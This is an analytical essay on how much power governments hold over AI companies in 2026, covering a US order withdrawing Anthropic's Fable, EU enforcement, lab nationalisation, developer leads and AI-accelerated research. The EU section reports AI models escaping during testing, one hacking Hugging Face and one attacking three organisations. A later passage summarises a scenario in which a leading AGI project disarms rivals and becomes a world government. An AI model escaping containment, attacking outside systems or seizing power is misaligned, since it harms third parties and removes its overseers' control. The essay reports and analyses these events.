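The threat of an order can be enough to make a company comply. Suppose delaying a model's launch would cost a company $300 million, and an order to withdraw the model after launch would cost it $1 billion. The company should agree to the delay if it thinks refusing carries more than a 30% chance of such an order. An executive order from June invites developers to show the government their models up to 30 days before release, which is supposed to be voluntary. But when a congressman asked in July how officials could get the next lab to come forward, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce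 Department, answered that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal", according to S&P Global (2026).

### What the June order showed

One reading is that the American government still has firm control over AI companies. It needed only a letter from Lutnick, not police or a court, to get Anthropic to withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic did so the same evening and apologised to its customers. On this reading, its compliance is evidence against the view that AI companies already rank above governments.

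This power works only on models that people reach through a company's servers, and only if the government can punish the company. In the same week, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it claims is at the frontier, and a government cannot recall a model by letter once people have downloaded it. The order also did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using Fable and Mythos inside the company. If Ball is right that the most important decisions concern internal use, the government showed that it could control the less important use.

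On the other reading, the episode showed that the government was weak, because it could not judge the risk, acted on a rival's tip and gave in to economic pressure within three weeks. Each of these claims needs some correction.

The government had people who could judge the risk, and they had tested Fable before its release. The problem seems to have been the link between them and the officials who made the decision. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and that other companies' models could find the same flaws without a workaround. Kessler told Congress that the government makes its own assessments and that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", though he would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He also said that no other department had to review the letter. Officials have not published the evidence, so outsiders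 can't tell whether they saw a serious danger or panicked over a minor one.

Amazon competes with Anthropic's models, but it has also invested in the company and shares its largest data centre. It stood to lose money if Anthropic's best models went off the market, which makes its warning more believable than one from a pure competitor. Still, officials learned about a risk from a company after their own tests had raised no alarm, and the companies that notice the next problem might have reasons to keep quiet.

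Before the retreat, officials faced complaints from cybersecurity experts, members of Congress and allied governments, which raised the matter at the G7 summit. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt new releases across the industry. Economic pressure is a reasonable guess at the cause, but it isn't established, because nobody in the government has said that lost business changed its mind. The government still had Anthropic's promises and OpenAI's delay.

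The first reading is right about the government's power to stop things, and the second is mostly right about its judgement. The Pentagon's dispute also shows something neither reading covers, which is that stopping a company is much easier than making it do something new. The government closed Fable in an evening, but after more than half a year of threats, bans and lawsuits, Anthropic still had not agreed to drop the two restrictions. Lambert's view that officials are rushing to use influence they fear losing may explain their haste, but acting quickly doesn't give them the power to direct what a company does.

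### Europe's slower powers

The European Union, by contrast, has started with a public law and few orders. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

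The first test is the European Commission's response to AI accidents during the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had got onto the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for details, including whether the attacks had affected anyone in the EU. It plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

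The AI Act exempts research, and the models escaped during internal tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers such cases. The Commission might argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own research. If that argument succeeds, a government will gain some authority over what happens inside an AI company before any release, which the June order did not attempt. Otherwise, the EU's powers will mostly begin when a model goes on sale.

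A fine of 3% of yearly sales is modest, equal to about 11 days of sales. Lutnick's letter kept Anthropic's two newest models off the market for longer than that, although the company could keep selling its others. Restricting market access would hurt more, but it would also take the models away from European users while the rest of the world kept them. Bloomberg notes that the investigations could also anger President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. So although the Commission has clearer legal powers than Lutnick had in June, it is less free to use them.

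### Anthropic's own proposal

Anthropic said in June that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Model evaluators would need no licence, and the law would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

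A bill like this would almost certainly have prevented the June order, because spoken claims about a narrow flaw would persuade few judges that a catastrophe was imminent. That would have spared Anthropic's customers a lot of trouble, but the same test would also protect models that are dangerous without seeming imminently catastrophic. Suppose each of ten models has an independent 5% chance of contributing to a disaster in the next few years. The government could not block any of them, yet the chance of at least one disaster would be about 40%.

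Congress has considered other ways to limit the executive. In June, both chambers' drafts of the yearly defence bill would have made it harder to call a company a supply chain risk, and Representative Josh Gottheimer was preparing a bill to make testing of frontier models mandatory. These proposals would improve the government's judgement more than they would increase its power. Under mandatory testing, officials would have to examine every leading model, and a company could cite the results if officials later overreacted. The pledge that the president and AI executives signed in September instead left audits to the companies' own boards.

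### China's hold on its companies

China's government controls its AI companies more through ownership and people than through orders about particular models. Manus, which makes AI agents, was founded in China and later moved its headquarters to Singapore. When Meta bought it, the Chinese government barred the sale. Transformer reported in June that Manus' original Chinese investors planned to buy it back for $2 billion. Moving abroad did not put the company beyond the government's control, presumably because its founders and investors still had a lot to lose in China.

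DeepSeek's fundraising shows a less visible kind of state control. The company raised $7.4 billion at a valuation of more than $50 billion, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had the new investors put their money into a partnership he manages. Among them, only the national AI fund got voting rights, which gives the state a say in the company while Liang keeps day-to-day control.

An American president has nothing comparable at Anthropic or OpenAI. But Chinese developers release many of their best models as open weights, so their government has more control over the companies than over the models.

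### Taking over a lab

If a government can order a company to stop work but cannot direct that work, it might take the company over. Supporters of nationalisation can point out that voters can remove a president but not the founders of Anthropic. A single public project would also be easier to guard, and it would not have to race against other American labs. The main argument against nationalisation is that it would put the best AI directly under the head of government, and nonplus's estimates suggest that heads of government threaten everyone else's influence more than company leaders do.

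Some versions are milder. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use, would leave the owners in place. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June to take half of the major AI companies' equity through a one-time tax and put it into a $7 trillion public fund, Transformer reports. The fund could not sell its shares. But owning half the equity would not necessarily give the fund half the control, because Anthropic's founders would still outvote it on most matters through their special share.

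Seizing an AI company outright would face legal and financial obstacles. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over the country's steel mills without permission from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. Anthropic alone expects investors to value it at over a trillion dollars, roughly a seventh of what the federal government spends in a year.

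The practical obstacle to commanding an AI company is that its staff can resign. Soldiers could occupy a data centre in an afternoon and copy the parameters of every model in it, and the government could then run those models indefinitely. But Anthropic told the court in California that it can't update Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. The parameters don't record which experiments failed, why the last training run nearly went wrong, or what the team meant to try next, and the government would need the staff for much of that knowledge.

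Many AI company employees might resist government orders. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, although their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, its staff helped force them to take him back. A secret national project would probably also have to turn away many foreign researchers, as the June order did for a time at Anthropic.

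Losing staff could wipe out whatever the government had hoped to capture by seizing a lab. If the lab is six months ahead of its nearest rival and so many people leave that its progress slows by half, the rival gains half a month on it every month and draws level after a year. The government can seize an American rival too, and lose its staff as well, but if the rival is Chinese, the seizure has given away the lead it was meant to protect.

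Researchers can make a government takeover of a lab less useful by resigning, but this protection shrinks as AI takes over research. If AI systems ran most of the experiments and kept full records of them, whoever controlled the computers would also have most of the knowledge, and resignations would matter much less. A government could therefore become more able to take over a lab even as it becomes less able to supervise one. It would still need a few trusted people who could tell whether the seized systems were working for it, and today most people with that skill work for the labs.

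### Signs that the balance is changing

The time a government needs to replace a supplier is probably the best single measure of its power over AI companies, because it can be compared across disputes. The Pentagon moved most of its users off Claude in about four months. If a similar move took two years in 2028, or if officials gave up halfway, companies would have gained a lot of power, whatever the law said. Another sign of company power would be a government exempting its own agencies from a ban at the start because they couldn't work without the banned model. In June, agencies were among the first to get Mythos back, but they went without it for two weeks.

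Better judgement would show in the reasons officials give. Anthropic and the White House were reportedly working on shared benchmarks for how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is. The government will have learned something from June if its next order cites a published test that the model failed and that other companies' models must also pass, but another private letter after another phone call would suggest that it hasn't.

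A government that could make a company change its internal research, and check that it had done so, would have more control than any Western government showed in 2026. The Commission's investigations come closest to attempting this. The clearest sign that a government was losing control would be a company openly disobeying it. Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court, but it switched off Fable when the Commerce Department told it to. If a leading developer keeps its model running after such an order, and officials decide that punishing it would do too much harm, the government will have lost the power it used on 12 June.

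## How large a lead one AI developer can hold

A government can punish a disobedient AI developer without losing much if another company can soon do the same work. If the developer is far ahead, the government has to give in or go without the best AI. The size of the lead matters in the other disputes too. Plotters of a coup need AI that their opponents can't match. A middle power can manage without a frontier developer if it can download something nearly as good. Investors who backed the second-best lab will do well if several labs share the profits, but badly if one lab takes almost all of them. In each case a large lead favours one company or state at the expense of many others who would have some influence if the lead were small. The faster AI progresses, the more can change before the others respond.

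### What a three-month lead is worth

People usually measure leads in months. If capability doubles every T months and a rival follows the same path L months behind, the leader's capability is 2^(L/T) times the rival's.

| Capability doubles every | Factor for a three-month lead | Lead needed to be ten times ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.2 | 40 months |
| 7 months | 1.3 | 23 months |
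| 3.5 months | 1.8 | 12 months |
| 1 month | 8 | 3.3 months |

The middle two rates come from the research nonprofit METR, which estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR first estimated that this length doubled every seven months, but the estimate for more recent models is every three and a half months.

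A follower's lag, measured in months, can therefore shrink while the capability gap stays the same. If the lag falls from ten months to five while the doubling time falls from seven months to three and a half, the leader is still ahead by a factor of 2.7. Zvi makes this point in *On Kimi K3*, which discusses an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. He thinks the model is at least four months behind the frontier, with a median guess of six. That is fewer months than before, but he says each month now brings more progress.

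Capability has no natural unit, so these factors don't translate directly into power. A bank with well-patched software may be safe from an attacker whether the attacker's AI can work for two hours or sixteen, while a trading firm might lose money to a rival whose AI is only slightly better.

### From leading project to world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note published as work in progress, describes how a large enough lead could end with one project governing the world. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whom it should obey. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then control that AGI and the systems it went on to build. If a large intelligence explosion followed, the project might soon be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing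 superintelligence. Whether to give power back, for instance by publishing its models, would be up to the project.

For this to happen, the AI has to do what the board wants. The explosion also has to be fast enough that rivals can't catch up, and to last long enough to make the lead decisive. The project must need little from outsiders, because anyone who can stop TSMC's deliveries can stop a project that needs new chips every month. Forethought thinks the evidence can't rule out an explosion like this, but lists other possible outcomes, including one in which competitors soon catch up and little changes.

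Forethought considers a private company the least likely to become a world government, because its own government starts with far more force, can monitor the company and can take it over. That assumes officials notice in time. In June 2026 the US government withdrew two released models within hours, but it has not shown that it would know about a much stronger model that a company kept to itself.

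If this scenario is a serious possibility, Forethought sees advantages in a coalition of democracies building the first AGI, under a temporary agreement that members would have to renegotiate. Larger countries would get more votes. If each country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The number of votes would be fixed, so that no country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. Countries outside the coalition would get major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, which would give them less reason to steal the models or attack the project.

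Following this advice would make a world government less autocratic but also harder to prevent. Other countries might restrain an American project by threatening war or withholding parts for making chips. Forethought acknowledges that a coalition of all the important chipmaking countries would have much less to fear from either threat.

### How close the followers are

Open-weight models are a good test of how quickly a lead disappears, because anyone with enough hardware can use them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka compared the release dates of the main open-weight models since May 2024 with those of the first publicly available closed models to score as well on the same index. Most were two to six months behind. The best, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out 64 days after the closed model it matched, Claude Fable 5.1. No better open model had appeared by 3 December,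 so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind.

How far open-weight models trail the frontier depends on what researchers test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026, but six to seven months for cybersecurity in October. Epoch AI compares the four-month gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. The best open model it tested was Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI, which tests models for the US government, found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model in cybersecurity but only a six-month-old one overall.

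Developers can also tune models for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months where the test data is public and eight to ten months where it is private. The larger figure is probably a better guide to the gap on unfamiliar work.

The leading developer's closest rival is usually another closed lab. In November, Epoch AI's *Publications* page listed Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on its general index. One company's lead over everyone else is therefore shorter than the closed labs' lead over open models, at least among publicly available models.

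### What a gap in months leaves out

These comparisons measure a follower's lag from the date a closed model is released. If the developer had already used the model internally for three months, a follower that looks four months behind is really seven months behind. One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, and Zvi thinks Moonshot did some of this with Claude. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't use, so the hidden part of the lead is harder to copy. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, the delay held back the public more than it did OpenAI.

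A second omission is computing power. Of two groups with equally good models, one may be able to run a hundred copies and the other a million. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the setup Mozilla lists for running Kimi K3 needs 64 or more AI chips. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was already using the equivalent of about 1.2 million Nvidia H100s, or roughly 19,000 times as many. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

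The same difference exists between countries. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the AI computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A Chinese lab four months behind in model quality could be much further behind in how much work its models can do.

Falling costs help followers with both problems. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an AI service that costs $1 million to run today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $5,900 in two. The rate varies a lot between tests, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual declines of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. Models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a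 year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

This is enough for a follower that needs AI to reach a fixed standard, such as a tax office checking returns accurately. It helps much less in a direct contest, because by the time last year's best AI is cheap, an opponent at the frontier has something better and can also run more copies for the same money.

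### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

A lead will grow if the leader's AI helps it improve faster than its rivals. The evidence on how much AI already speeds up research is mixed.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant overall acceleration. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), a Russian account of that report, AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human work. An index built from 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, 30% faster than the 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Google DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more investment and computing power.

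AI can write most of a lab's code without speeding up its research much. Suppose an experiment takes five days to program and five days to run. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the whole job takes 5.5 days, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even instant programming would only double the pace. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) lists computing power and hard-to-automate tasks as possible limits of this kind.

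Judgement may be another limit. Epoch AI's October experiment, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. The agents had dropped promising ideas after testing them on poor data, and had spent less than half their budget for using AI models. But these experiments tested whether agents could do research alone, and a lab can speed up a lot while people still choose the ideas.

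METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration* found a larger effect at Anthropic. In the passages quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration. It sees no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year, but is not confident. METR had access to scores for unreleased models, but Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from the public version.

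The two labs' results are closer than they look. A 30% increase at Google DeepMind is at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. Google DeepMind also compared the months before and after April 2026, so any speed-up before then would have raised the baseline.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's contribution to its own improvement was driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities (Mathur 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). The interview gave no figure for the size of the effect, as unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升* (2026) points out. Google had released more models since October, so the situation may have changed, but a chief executive also has a commercial reason to describe progress this way. The October report is better evidence for the period it covers because it includes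 measurements.

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, moved its forecasts earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a lot. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35–65%. The forecast rests mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research, so it adds little independent evidence of that speed-up. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is later, in March 2028.

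If the leader doubled its pace and its rivals did not, a three-month lead would grow within a year to one that a rival would need 15 months to close at the old pace, even if the leader then stood still. But the other leading labs use AI for research too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents completed rose from 23% to 46%, among tasks that take a person two to four hours. If every leading lab speeds up equally, their order may not change, but each month of lead represents more progress, and labs with few chips fall further behind.

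AI can speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose each doubling of capability requires twice as much research as the one before. The doublings keep coming at the same rate only if each one also makes researchers twice as productive. If researchers become only 50% more productive, each doubling takes a third longer than the last. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that AI's contribution to its own progress would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If Naam is right, a lead could still become valuable, but rivals would have more time to respond than in Forethought's scenario.

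It also matters how much AI changes the world before an explosion starts. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* contrasts a sudden explosion in a world much like today's with one that follows a long economic boom. In the sudden case, today's governments would have to deal with superintelligence almost without warning. After a boom, governments would have more experience with AI, but they might already have fallen behind private groups, and different people might be in power.

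### Restricting open-weight models

A government could lengthen the closed labs' lead by restricting their open-weight competitors. In July 2026, Lambert's *6 months to live for open models* described reports that the White House was discussing an executive order on open models. Lambert thought the order would probably cover only Chinese models and government use at first, but he expected growing pressure to ban or indefinitely delay any open model clearly more capable than GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2.

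There is a security argument for delaying open models. The AI Security Institute notes that users can remove an open model's safeguards. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks, for about $1,000 each. A delay of several months before such a model becomes available gives defenders time to repair their systems using closed models.

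An American ban on open models would give institutions little extra time if China allowed the same models. Lambert points out that criminals could still download them, while American companies that obeyed the law could not. Suppose open models are four months behind closed ones and the United States freezes the legal ones at their present level. A year later, American businesses would have open models that were 16 months behind, while users elsewhere would have ones that were still four months behind. The closed labs could charge their American customers more, but their lead over China would be no larger.

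Lambert therefore thinks that only a global agreement could limit how capable open models become, and that no such agreement is close. Lambert also accuses Anthropic of using complaints about distillation to get rid of Chinese competitors. Lambert builds open models and so also has an interest in the outcome, but the conflict of interest Lambert describes is real, because a lab that warns about dangerous open models could profit from a ban on them even if it is right about the danger.

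A developer can extend its lead without any new law by keeping its best model for its own use, but it then gives up the revenue from selling that model. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and few companies could pay that for long without customers or very patient investors. A government that wanted a secret lead could cover the cost instead.
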